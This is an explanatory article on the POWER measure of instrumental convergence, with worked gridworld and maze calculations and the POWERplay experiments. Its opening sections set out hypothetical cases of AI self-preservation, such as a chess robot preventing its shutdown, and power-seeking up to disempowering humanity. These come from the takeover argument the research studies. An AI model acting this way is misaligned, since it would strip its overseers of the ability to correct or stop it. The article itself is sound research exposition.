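# The POWER measure in gridworlds, and how layout and noise affect an agent's control over its future

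## What problem was POWER invented to study?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying active, gathering resources and keeping their options open. In 2019 Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, proposed a measure called POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word) that lets researchers examine this thesis mathematically. It assigns each situation a number for roughly how well an ideal agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals the agent might have. The main experiments with POWER take place in gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a grid.

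The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this thesis before POWER was invented. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification, and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody built in a fear of death. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

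In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and its usual wording. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate achievements because these would raise their chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The final goals can be very odd, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi. They can also seem modest. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as this didn't interfere with anything that mattered to it. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

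The same reasoning implies a danger to humans. Bostrom noted that people are made of usable matter and might interfere with an agent's plans, so an agent bent on calculating pi could have reason to remove them without any ill will. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a longer argument for existential risk, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. On this argument, people will become able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than agents with subtly wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the latter will seek power over humans, up to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The step from wrong goals to power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, which implies that a great many wrong goals lead to the same conflict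 with humans. Otherwise, a system with a wrong goal might simply do the wrong job. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's wording joins two claims, that power would be useful for many goals and that agents will therefore pursue it, and he doubts that the second holds in the strong form the risk argument needs. POWER was designed to study the first claim.

### From an argument to a model

Many people rejected the argument outright. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, collected their objections. Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, which would push intelligent systems towards ethical behaviour. The physicist Frank Tipler held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values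 at all. In 2019 some of the best-known researchers in the field debated the question in public. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange, which began with a short opinion piece by Yann LeCun titled "don't fear the Terminator". Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, cited that debate and reported the sceptics' central objection that people who expect machines to seek power are reading a human trait into them.

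Verbal argument was unlikely to settle this, because nobody had defined the thesis's key phrases. A "wide range" of goals could mean most goals or merely a long list of them. Each side can also easily produce examples. A believer can point to the chess robot, while a sceptic can describe an agent whose goal is to be switched off and conclude that the supposed convergence comes from the choice of examples. Turner's plain-language account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, replaces the vague question with one that has an answer. It assumes that the agent acts optimally and asks how probable it is that avoiding shutdown is optimal, given a description of the environment and a set of beliefs about which goals the agent might have.

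A model of this kind also helps address the objection that it is anthropomorphic to expect AI to seek power. The model consists of situations, choices and scores, with no evolved instincts or ambition, so human psychology cannot explain any power-seeking that appears in it. Theorems about the model cannot establish whether any real AI system resembles it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who described the existing arguments as purely philosophical, had already built one such model. They divided a universe into regions, each in some state. The agent has a pool of resources, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Some actions consume resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. They proved that every optimal plan extracts resources from a region if the agent doesn't care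 what happens there, can recover any resources it uses to do so, and can use what it extracts to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent scores points for ones, gains a unit of energy by burning a bit, and spends a unit to flip a bit. In a region that earns it no points, it burns every bit, or every bit but one, provided that the other regions contain enough zeros worth flipping. It would do this even if people lived there. An agent that does care about the region turns as many of its bits as it can into ones, regardless of what the inhabitants would prefer.

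Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems were not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. They also listed limits of their model: the agent is a perfect optimiser, and it stands outside its environment. A modeller who wants to study shutdown therefore has to add it by hand, for instance as a condition after which none of the agent's actions has any effect. This is awkward because the most famous example of the thesis is a robot resisting the off switch.

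In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner objects instead that the earlier model makes the agent's goals depend on "resources", and asks what resources are and why goals must depend on them. This description is slightly inaccurate, since in the 2016 model the goals concern the states of regions and resources only unlock actions. But the objection still holds, because the modeler has to decide in advance what counts as a resource, and stipulating that having more of it never hurts already assumes much of the conclusion.

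Turner's own approach assumes only a set of situations, the moves between them, and goals that assign a score to each situation. It doesn't label anything a "resource", so if some positions are useful for many goals, that has to follow from the environment's structure. His first version covered only environments without chance, but the theory later grew to include chance. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It proved that, under certain conditions, optimal behaviour tends towards positions of high POWER.

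This work was all theoretical, and its worked examples were mostly small diagrams. In 2022 Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied POWER experimentally, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. They computed it cell by cell in gridworlds and mazes, and extended the definition to two agents sharing a grid. Harris said they chose gridworlds because they are easy to compute with and because readers can see the results when each cell is coloured by its POWER. That October Gladstone AI, the company he co-founded, released the code as an open-source Python toolkit called POWERplay, so that other people could run their own thought experiments about power on a computer.

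### The vocabulary, in nine cells

A three-by-three grid is enough to introduce the ten or so technical terms needed for the rest of the subject. Harris and Suo start from the same grid.

An agent occupies one of the nine cells. Each cell is a *state*, a complete description of the situation at one moment. In a richer environment such as Pac-Man, a state would be the whole screen, including the ghosts. In every state the agent has a set of *actions*. Here it can stay put or move up, down, left or right if there is a cell in that direction, so it has three actions in a corner, four in the middle of an edge and five in the centre.

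A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a given next state. If every transition probability is 0 or 1, the transitions are *deterministic*. For example, an agent in the bottom-left corner that chooses "right" always arrives in the bottom-middle cell. Otherwise, the transitions are *stochastic*. On a slippery floor, the same choice might move the agent right with probability 0.8, move it up with probability 0.1, and leave it in the corner with probability 0.1. In either case, the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Models with this property, together with the rewards described next, are called *Markov decision processes*, or MDPs. A gridworld is an MDP whose states are the cells of a grid.

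A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The agent receives that number for every time step it spends in the state. Changing the reward function changes the agent's goal but not the grid or the available moves. This separation is important for POWER because it lets a researcher test thousands of goals in the same environment.

A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each would collect, with a correction for delay. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore collects a total of

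R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s) is the reward in state s. The *value* of a state under a policy is this total for an agent that starts there and follows the policy; where transitions are stochastic, it is the average total over everything that might happen. A high γ gives a long planning horizon. With γ close to 0, almost nothing counts beyond the next step.

Suppose the bottom-left corner gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the top-right corner gives 1, and the other seven cells give nothing. The floor is dry, so every move succeeds, and the agent starts in the bottom-left corner. It could stay there forever, or it could walk to the opposite corner, which takes four moves, and earn no reward for the three steps in between.

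With γ = 0.9, staying has a value of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. Walking has a value of 0.5 + 0.9⁴ ÷ (1 − 0.9), which is about 7.06, so the agent should walk. With γ = 0.5, staying has a value of 1 and walking has a value of 0.625, so the agent should stay. The better choice changes at γ ≈ 0.79. An *optimal policy* gives every state the highest value any policy could give it, and that value is the state's *optimal value*. In the two-corner example, the best policy depends on the planning horizon as well as the goal, even when the grid stays the same.

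### Three meanings of "power"

In everyday speech, a person has power if they can get things done, whatever those things are. Turner starts from that idea in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* and adds that power depends on circumstances. Money gives its owner considerable control on Earth, but would do little for somebody living alone near Alpha Centauri. The everyday word blurs some distinctions that matter when chance is involved, and the nine cells help to make those distinctions clear.

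It can refer to the range of states an agent *might end up in*. On a floor so slippery that the agent's actions make no difference, the agent slides at random to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is at each step. Given time, it could end up in any of the nine cells, but it has no control over which.

On a dry floor the agent can choose which states it reaches. From the centre it can be in any of five cells after one step, and no cell is more than two steps away. From a corner it can be in any of three cells after one step, and the opposite corner is four steps away. On the slippery floor the agent can also end up in any of the nine cells, but its choices don't determine which one.

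The value of having a choice also depends on the rewards in the cells, which a count of cells leaves out. If every cell gives a reward of 0.5, an agent with five cells to choose from does no better than an agent with one. If one cell gives 0.9 and another gives 0.1, an agent that can choose between them gets 0.9, while a coin toss would get it 0.5 on average, so the choice is worth 0.4. Distance matters too, because a reward four steps away keeps about 66 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.9, but about 6 per cent when γ is 0.5. An option that matters to a far-sighted agent can therefore be nearly worthless to a short-sighted one.

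POWER measures worth in this last sense, but without presupposing any particular goal. Harris asks the reader to imagine an agent that knows it will have a goal in the future, does not yet know which one, and has to decide where to position itself in the meantime. A person in that situation would save money, make contacts and learn things likely to be useful whether they became a janitor or President of the United States. An agent in a gridworld can choose only its cell, and a cell's POWER measures how good it is to be there when the agent gets its goal.

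## How is POWER defined and calculated?

Turner and colleagues turn that idea into a formula. For a state s and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R. E is the expected value, or the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. These likelihoods form the *reward distribution* D, which the researcher has to choose. The formula works for any D that keeps rewards within fixed limits. Harris, in *Summary of the sequence*, gives each cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so each cell's mean reward is 1/2. Independence is a contested assumption, but it makes small cases solvable by hand.

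### What each part does

The order of the steps matters: the agent learns its goal, acts as well as possible for that goal, and only then are the results averaged over goals. Suppose an agent can step onto either of two cells and stay there, and each cell's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent knows both rewards, it takes the larger, which averages 2/3. If it had to choose before learning the rewards, it would average 1/2 whichever cell it picked. The largest of k such numbers averages k ÷ (k + 1), so a choice of three cells gives an average of 3/4 and a choice of four gives 4/5.

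The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for starting in s, whatever it then chooses. With uniform rewards, the subtraction lowers every state's average value by 1/2, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of states. Without it, the normalised value of a state would combine the starting reward, with weight 1 − γ, and POWER, with weight γ. For an agent with γ = 0.01, the starting reward would have 99 per cent of the weight.

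The subtraction leaves a sum of future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The factor at the front of the formula is one divided by this total, so it turns the sum into a weighted average. This puts POWER on the same scale as the rewards, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. Without the factor, a far-sighted agent would look powerful merely because more of its future counts, and POWER would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. Thorstad explains the factor and the subtraction in the same way.

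There is a simpler way to write the same quantity. The optimal value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the value of the best next move. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the second part, and its γ cancels the γ in the denominator:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[value of the best next move]

The value of a move is the optimal value of the cell it leads to. On a slippery floor, it is the average optimal value of the cells the move might lead to, because the agent must choose before it knows where it will slide. As γ approaches 0, rewards after the next step stop counting, and POWER becomes the expected reward of the best cell the agent can occupy one step from now.

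### Why POWER never falls below 1/2

Suppose the agent's actions make no difference to where it goes, as on the floor where it slid around at random. It will still visit some sequence of cells. A goal can influence that sequence only through the agent's choices, and the choices have no effect, so the agent visits the same cells with the same probabilities whatever its goal is. At each future step, its reward averaged over all goals is therefore 1/2. Putting this into the second formula gives

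(1 − γ) × (1/2 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + …) = 1/2

at every state and for every γ.

POWER would also be 1/2 if a conveyor belt carried the agent around the grid on a fixed route, or if the agent could never leave its cell, so the result doesn't depend on randomness. Turner and colleagues calculate 1/2 for an inescapable state, which is how such models usually represent an agent that someone has shut down. With uniform rewards, the formula also gives 1/2 for an agent that has used up all its options by single-mindedly pursuing one goal. Harris once told a commenter that such an agent should end up at "zero POWER", which is fine as a figure of speech but isn't the calculated value.

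No state can have a POWER below 1/2. An agent that ignored its goal and followed a fixed plan would earn an average reward of 1/2 per step, and an optimal agent does at least as well. Any POWER above 1/2 comes from the agent fitting its actions to its goal. At a POWER of 0.75, for example, doing so raises its average reward per step from 0.5 to 0.75.

An agent can also be limited to the minimum because it doesn't know how to use its options. Ordinary POWER leaves this out because it assumes optimal behaviour. This gives odd results, such as implying that a lottery ticket buyer has the power to win because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, a far-sighted agent can settle in any of five final states, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number.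 An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random and gets the mean reward, 1/2. Once it learns to reach the three easy states, it gets the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, and if it masters all five it gets 5/6. Ordinary POWER is 5/6 regardless of what the agent knows.

The excess over the floor measures the value of control only if every cell has the same mean reward. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER mixes up control with luck, since a state that gives high reward regardless of what the agent does has high POWER even though the agent can't steer anything. Suppose D gave one inescapable cell a reward between 0.8 and 1. That cell would have a POWER of 0.9, well above the 2/3 for an agent that can choose freely between two ordinary cells. Subtracting R(s) doesn't help, because it removes only the first step's reward and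 the agent still gets the same reward at every later step.

I think the objection is correct about the general definition, but it doesn't apply when all cells have the same mean reward, because then no cell is better than another on average. When the means differ, a researcher can still isolate control by comparing POWER with the most reward an agent could get from the same state without knowing its particular goal.

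### A corridor with three cells

An example gridworld has three cells in a row, with rewards a on the left, b in the middle and c on the right. Moves always succeed, and at each step the agent can stay or move to an adjacent cell.

One step after starting in the middle, the agent can be in whichever cell has the highest reward, and it can stay there forever. The largest of three random rewards averages 3/4, so the middle cell has a POWER of 3/4 no matter how far ahead the agent plans.

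The left cell takes more work. Each of the three cells is equally likely to have the highest reward. If it is the left or the middle cell, the agent can again be there after one step, so it does as well as it would have done from the middle. If it is the right cell, the agent is two steps away and has to choose between two plans:

- Stay on the left forever, for an average reward of a.
- Walk through the middle to the right, for a weighted average of (1 − γ)b + γc.

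Suppose the rewards are 0.6 on the left, 0.2 in the middle and 0.9 on the right. The agent should never settle in the middle, since both neighbouring cells are better. If it starts on the left with γ = 0.5, walking to the right cell gives 0.55, so it should stay on the left and get 0.6. With γ = 0.9, walking gives 0.83, so it should go. If it starts in the middle, it gets 0.9 for either value of γ.

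The gap between the two starting points is therefore what the agent loses by starting one step further away. It loses c − a if it stays and (1 − γ)(c − b) if it walks, and it picks the smaller loss. To average this loss, we can write c − a as c × u and c − b as c × w. Given that c is the highest reward, u and w are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is c times the smaller of u and (1 − γ)w.

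For any fixed number x between 0 and 1, the smaller of u and x averages x − x²/2. Putting x = (1 − γ)w and averaging over w gives (1 − γ)/2 − (1 − γ)²/6. The highest of three rewards averages 3/4, and the right cell has the highest reward a third of the time. Multiplying by both and simplifying gives

POWER of an end cell = 3/4 − (1 − γ)(2 + γ) ÷ 24

| γ | End cell | Middle cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
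| approaching 0 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.75 | 0.052 |
| 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.749 | 0.75 | 0.00125 |
| approaching 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A very short-sighted agent at the end of the corridor has two cells to choose from, so its POWER is 2/3. A very far-sighted agent loses little by taking an extra step to reach the best cell, so starting at the end is almost no disadvantage.

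Harris states that POWER always rises with the planning horizon, but the middle cell's POWER stays the same, and Turner and colleagues give an example where POWER falls. In their example, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. When the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) ÷ (1 + γ), which drops from 2/3 for a short-sighted agent to about 0.583 for a far-sighted one. POWER can't fall as γ rises in a gridworld where moves always succeed and the agent may stay put, because the agent leaves a cell only for a future at least as good as staying.

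### Upper limits and smoothness

Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER is at most the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, because an agent can't do better than collecting that reward at every future step. With uniform rewards, this bound is 3/4 for three cells and 0.9 for the nine-cell grid. A state has POWER equal to this bound at every γ if the agent can get from it to any state in one step with certainty and can then stay there. The middle of the corridor meets this condition.

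They also prove that there is a fixed bound on how steeply POWER can rise or fall as γ changes. The original formula breaks down at both ends of the range. At γ = 0 it divides by zero, and at γ = 1 it multiplies a usually infinite sum by zero. But because of the bound, POWER approaches a definite number at each end, so it can be defined there too. The bound also means that if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does for every γ close enough to 1, which corresponds to a very far-sighted agent.

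The proof starts with a single policy and a single reward function. The policy's value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and Turner and colleagues show that its slope is bounded. Because there are finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, one bound covers all of them. Taking the best policy for each reward function and then averaging over reward functions can't make the slope exceed that bound.

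Third, the POWER of two neighbouring states differs by at most 1 − γ if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move from either state to the other in one certain step. An agent in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one. At worst it earns nothing on that step, and it then has everything the better state offers. In the corridor, the limit at γ = 0.99 is 0.01, about eight times the true difference. By the same argument, the POWER of two cells d moves apart can differ by at most d × (1 − γ).

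The condition that the agent can move both ways is essential. Suppose an agent stands beside a pit that it can enter but never leave. It can stay where it is or enter the pit, so it can choose between two rewards and its POWER is 2/3. Inside the pit, its POWER is 1/2. The difference is 1/6 however far-sighted the agent is, because it can't leave the pit.

### Estimating POWER by sampling

Exact answers become hard to find as the grid grows, because there are more and more routes to compare and different routes are best for different goals. For small environments without chance, Turner and colleagues published code that computes POWER under uniform rewards. In larger gridworlds, Harris draws random goals and solves for the best behaviour under each one. The full procedure is:

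1. Fix the grid, the moves and their probabilities, the discount factor γ and the reward distribution D.
2. Draw a reward function from D. With uniform rewards, this means one random number for each cell.
3. Find the optimal value of every cell by *value iteration*. Start with a value of 0 everywhere. Replace each cell's value with its reward plus γ times the value of the best available move, according to the current values. Repeat until the values stop changing.
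4. For each cell, subtract its reward and multiply the result by (1 − γ) ÷ γ. This gives the cell's score for that goal.
5. Return to step 2 and draw a new reward function. After enough draws, average each cell's scores.

For the corridor with rewards 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the first pass of value iteration gives values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. The second gives 0.9, 0.65 and 1.35, and the third gives 1.05, 0.875 and 1.575. The values converge to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.8. Subtracting the rewards leaves 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which are the scores because the factor is 1 at γ = 0.5. They match the earlier calculation, in which the agent did best by staying on the left if it started there and got 0.9 if it started in the middle.

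Value iteration is slower for long horizons, because each pass is only guaranteed to reduce the remaining error to γ times its previous size. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, guaranteeing that every score is within 0.0001 of its true value takes 15 passes at γ = 0.5 and 918 at γ = 0.99.

The other source of error is the random draw of goals. In the middle of the corridor, the score for a single goal is the largest of three random numbers, which has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws. The error is about 0.006 after 1,000 draws and 0.002 after 10,000.

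For the corridor at γ = 0.99, the true difference between the middle and the end is only 0.00125. Whether a researcher can detect it with an error of 0.006 depends on the sampling method. If the two cells get separate sets of 1,000 reward functions, the typical error in the difference between them is about 0.0087, seven times the difference itself. The estimate would put the end cell ahead of the middle almost as often as behind it. Reducing the error to half the true difference would take roughly 190,000 draws per cell.

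If both cells are scored on the same reward functions, most of the error cancels when their scores are compared, because a draw with high rewards raises both scores and one with low rewards lowers both. The scores are identical for two thirds of reward functions, and the middle cell scores higher by at most 0.01 for the rest. With 1,000 shared draws, the typical error in the difference is about 0.00007, which is small enough to show the gap clearly.

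Within a single run, sharing reward functions across cells takes no extra computation, because value iteration solves every cell for the same reward function at once. Separate runs don't share them automatically, so when a researcher compares two runs, such as the same grid with and without noise or with and without an extra wall, it's worth saving the reward functions from the first and reusing them in the second. Sharing doesn't make the overall level of POWER more accurate, so a whole map can still be 0.006 too high or too low even when the differences between its cells are reliable.

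### POWERplay

Other researchers can use POWERplay, software that Gladstone AI first developed for its own research, instead of writing this procedure themselves. They can define their own environments and policies in Python, run experiments on an ordinary computer and plot the results. The software also supports some multi-agent cases.

The package includes commands for reproducing every figure in Harris and Suo's original series of posts, and example results that show new users what normal output looks like. The examples bring the download to about 500 megabytes. Gladstone AI hoped that a bright graduate student with a little Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

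## How do layout and planning horizon affect POWER?

For an agent with a very short planning horizon, POWER depends on n, the number of distinct cells it can be in after one move, including the one it already occupies. Its POWER is n ÷ (n + 1), the average value of the highest of n random rewards. Two actions that lead to the same cell count as one option.

In the three-by-three grid, this gives 3/4 for a corner, 4/5 for the middle of an edge and 5/6 for the centre. In a maze, a dead end has two next cells (itself and the way out), a corridor cell has three and a three-way junction has four, so their POWER is 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The corner of an open room therefore has the same POWER as the middle of a narrow corridor. Each extra exit adds less POWER than the one before. A second exit adds 0.083, a third 0.05 and a fourth 0.033.

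The rule is exact only in the limit as γ approaches 0, but it works well at γ = 0.01, where rewards after the next step have 1 per cent of the weight. If the agent can stay put and its moves always succeed, these later rewards can't lower its POWER, and in a maze they can raise it by at most 0.0033.

An agent with a short horizon, such as γ = 0.01, still knows the whole map and follows the best policy for its goal, but a reward ten steps away hardly counts towards that goal.

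### From junctions to the centre

Harris and Suo tested how POWER changes with the layout and the planning horizon. They estimated each cell's POWER by sampling goals and coloured the results from dark blue (lowest) to yellow (highest). On the three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners, as the rule predicts.

Their second environment was a maze on a seven-by-seven grid. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), which reuses the maze with two agents, reports that it has 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, junctions had the most POWER, dead ends the least, and corridors fell in between. Cells of the same type had roughly equal POWER wherever they were in the maze.

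Harris compares two of the junctions to show what this leaves out. Both let the agent move in three directions or stay, so a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at either. But the bottom-right corner is at least ten steps from one junction, while the other is within seven steps of every cell in the maze. At γ = 0.99 this difference matters, and the highest values cluster around a few cells near the middle of the maze. An animation that sweeps γ from 0.01 to 0.99 shows the highest values shifting from the scattered junctions to the centre.

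The same change appeared in the largest environment, which has 220 cells arranged in the irregular shape of a robot's face on a 20-by-20 grid. The pattern of POWER was determined by nearby openings for the short-sighted agent and by longer distances for the far-sighted one. Harris says he and Suo saw this at every scale they tried, though he calls that evidence anecdotal.

The text gives the discount factor for the short-sighted map of the robot face as 0.1 just before the map and 0.01 just after it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because at either value every cell with more next cells has a higher POWER than every cell with fewer. For example, even at γ = 0.1 the next step has 90 per cent of the weight, so a cell with four next cells has a POWER of at most 0.82, while a cell with five has at least 0.833. The printed numbers would differ only slightly. A dead end at the end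 of a corridor should have a POWER of about 0.667 at γ = 0.01 and 0.671 at γ = 0.1. Readers can check which value is correct by rerunning the experiment with the replication commands that Gladstone AI included in POWERplay.

### Why the centre wins

A far-sighted agent can reach the best cell from anywhere in the maze, so if it starts in a bad position, it loses only the rewards it misses while travelling. This loss is easy to estimate in a maze without loops, where only one route joins any two cells.

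Suppose γ is so close to 1 that the agent always heads for the cell with the highest reward, M. The cells it passes through have random rewards below M, which average M/2. Each step of travel therefore earns about M/2 less than staying at the best cell would, and this loss has a weight of about 1 − γ. In a large maze M is close to 1, so if one cell's average distance to the rest of the maze is a step longer than another's, its POWER is lower by about (1 − γ)/2.

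At long horizons, the POWER ranking of cells in such a maze depends on their average distance to all the other cells, and the number of exits matters only because it affects those distances. In a maze with loops, the ranking can differ slightly, because the agent can sometimes choose a route with better rewards along the way.

The two rankings can differ, as they do in a straight corridor of eight cells with a one-cell alcove off the second cell. The second cell is the only junction. A short-sighted agent has a POWER of 0.8 there, compared with 0.75 in the ordinary corridor cells and 0.667 at the dead ends. But the second cell is near one end of the corridor, so its average distance to the nine cells, counting itself, is 2.56 steps, compared with 2.11 for the fourth cell. For a far-sighted agent, the fourth cell has the highest POWER in the maze, even though it has only two exits. Its POWER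 exceeds the second cell's by about 0.2 × (1 − γ), or 0.002 at γ = 0.99.

### What "concentration" means

Every cell in these grids gains POWER as the horizon lengthens. Harris describes POWER as concentrating in fewer cells, which could wrongly suggest that the central cells gain at the expense of the others. If the agent can walk from any cell to any other and stay there, then as γ approaches 1 it can collect the highest reward in the grid for almost its whole future, wherever it starts. The POWER of every cell in a grid of N cells therefore approaches N ÷ (N + 1).

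| Cell | Next cells | POWER as γ approaches 0 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid, corner | 3 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 3×3 grid, edge | 4 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 3×3 grid, centre | 5 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 31-cell maze, dead end | 2 | 0.667 | 0.969 |
| 31-cell maze, corridor | 3 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| 31-cell maze, three-way junction | 4 | 0.800 | 0.969 |

The animation's colours don't show this convergence because Harris resets the colour scale for every value of γ, so yellow always marks the highest POWER in that frame and dark blue the lowest. A dark blue cell in the last frame has more POWER than a yellow cell in the first. At γ = 0.01, no cell in the maze can exceed 0.835. At γ = 0.99, every cell has at least 0.84, even if it is 30 moves from the best reward, the greatest distance possible with 31 cells.

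As the planning horizon lengthens, fewer cells rank near the top for POWER. In a straight corridor of 101 cells, 99 tie for first place when the agent is very short-sighted, because every cell except the two ends has three possible next cells. As γ approaches 1, POWER falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the middle, so only the 31 cells nearest the middle are in the top tenth of the range between the lowest and highest values. The range itself also shrinks towards zero.

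Whether this range matters depends on the units. POWER is an average, so a fixed loss at the start lowers it less when the future is longer. In total future reward, the lead of 0.002 in the corridor with the alcove is about 99 times as large, or 0.2 units, and it stays near 0.2 as γ rises further. A better starting position is therefore worth a roughly constant amount to a far-sighted agent, though that amount becomes a smaller share of the agent's total reward as γ rises.

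### Does POWER always rise with the horizon?

Harris argues that POWER increases with γ because the optimal value of a state does. He reasons that a far-sighted agent can consider more options than a short-sighted one and so never does worse. The optimal value does increase with γ when rewards can't be negative, but POWER is an average, and a larger total doesn't guarantee a larger average. The far-sighted agent also doesn't have more options, because both agents choose from the same policies and differ only in how they weigh the results.

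Raising γ never lowers POWER in any of the grids in the single-agent experiments, because there the agent leaves a cell only for a future at least as good as staying, and a higher γ gives that future more weight. POWER rises in every cell except those from which the agent can reach every other cell in one step, such as the middle of the three-cell corridor.

The argument fails if the agent can't hold on to a good position. Suppose it stands at the top of two slides. It must choose one, spends one step on it, and then drops into a pit that both slides share and that it can never leave. It can choose the better of the two slides, which averages 2/3, but it has no control over what follows, which averages 1/2. Its POWER is

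(1 − γ) × 2/3 + γ × 1/2

The agent's POWER is close to 0.667 when it is very short-sighted, and falls to 0.583 at γ = 0.5, 0.517 at γ = 0.9 and 0.502 at γ = 0.99. The agent's only choice affects its next step, and that step counts for less as the horizon gets longer.

If the choice comes later, the effect is reversed. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent must pass through a fixed sequence of k steps before reaching a state, its POWER at the start is

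(1 − γᵏ) × 1/2 + γᵏ × POWER of the state it reaches

for uniform rewards. Suppose a forced walk of ten steps leads to a choice between four permanent homes. The state where the agent chooses has a POWER of 0.8 at any γ. At the start of the walk, POWER is barely above 1/2 for γ = 0.5, about 0.60 for γ = 0.9 and 0.77 for γ = 0.99.

The timing of choices can also reverse the ranking of two states. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can step straight from one state into either of two final states, while from another it must wait one step and then choose from three. The first state's POWER is 2/3 at every γ, and the second's is 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher when γ is above 2/3.

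### One-way doors

The gap in that last example persists at long horizons. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the two states approaches 2/3 and 3/4, because an agent that starts in the first can never reach the final states available from the second. In a connected maze, by contrast, the gap between two cells closes because extra travel time becomes unimportant to a far-sighted agent.

In grids where moves always succeed and the agent can stay put, POWER approaches m ÷ (m + 1) as the planning horizon grows, where m is the number of cells the agent can eventually reach, including its own. The formula is the same as for the short-sighted agent, except that it now counts every cell the agent can ever reach. In a connected maze, m is the same everywhere, but one-way doors make it differ from place to place.

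Suppose a maze of 20 cells has a one-way door into a closed two-by-two room. As the agent plans further ahead, its POWER approaches 0.96 in the maze, where it can still reach all 24 cells, and 0.8 in the room, where it can reach only four. Planning even further ahead does not remove this difference. A short-sighted agent, however, can have more POWER in the room than in the maze, because each cell of the room has three next cells and a POWER of 0.75, while a dead end in the maze has a POWER of only 0.667.

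If the door led from the small room into the maze instead, going through it would reduce the agent's POWER much less. An agent in the room could reach 24 cells and an agent in the maze could reach 20, so their POWER would approach 0.960 and 0.952. How much POWER an agent loses through an irreversible move depends on how many reachable cells it gives up compared with how many it keeps.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers random moves and environments where the agent can't stay put. They compare the long-run patterns of behaviour available from each state, rather than the number of cells. A pattern records the share of time the agent spends in every state, such as settling in one cell or alternating between two cells forever. Suppose some relabelling of the states turns every pattern available from state B that could be best for some goal into a pattern available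 from state A. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, A has at least as much POWER as B in the limit as γ approaches 1. In that limit, how the agent reaches these patterns doesn't affect POWER.

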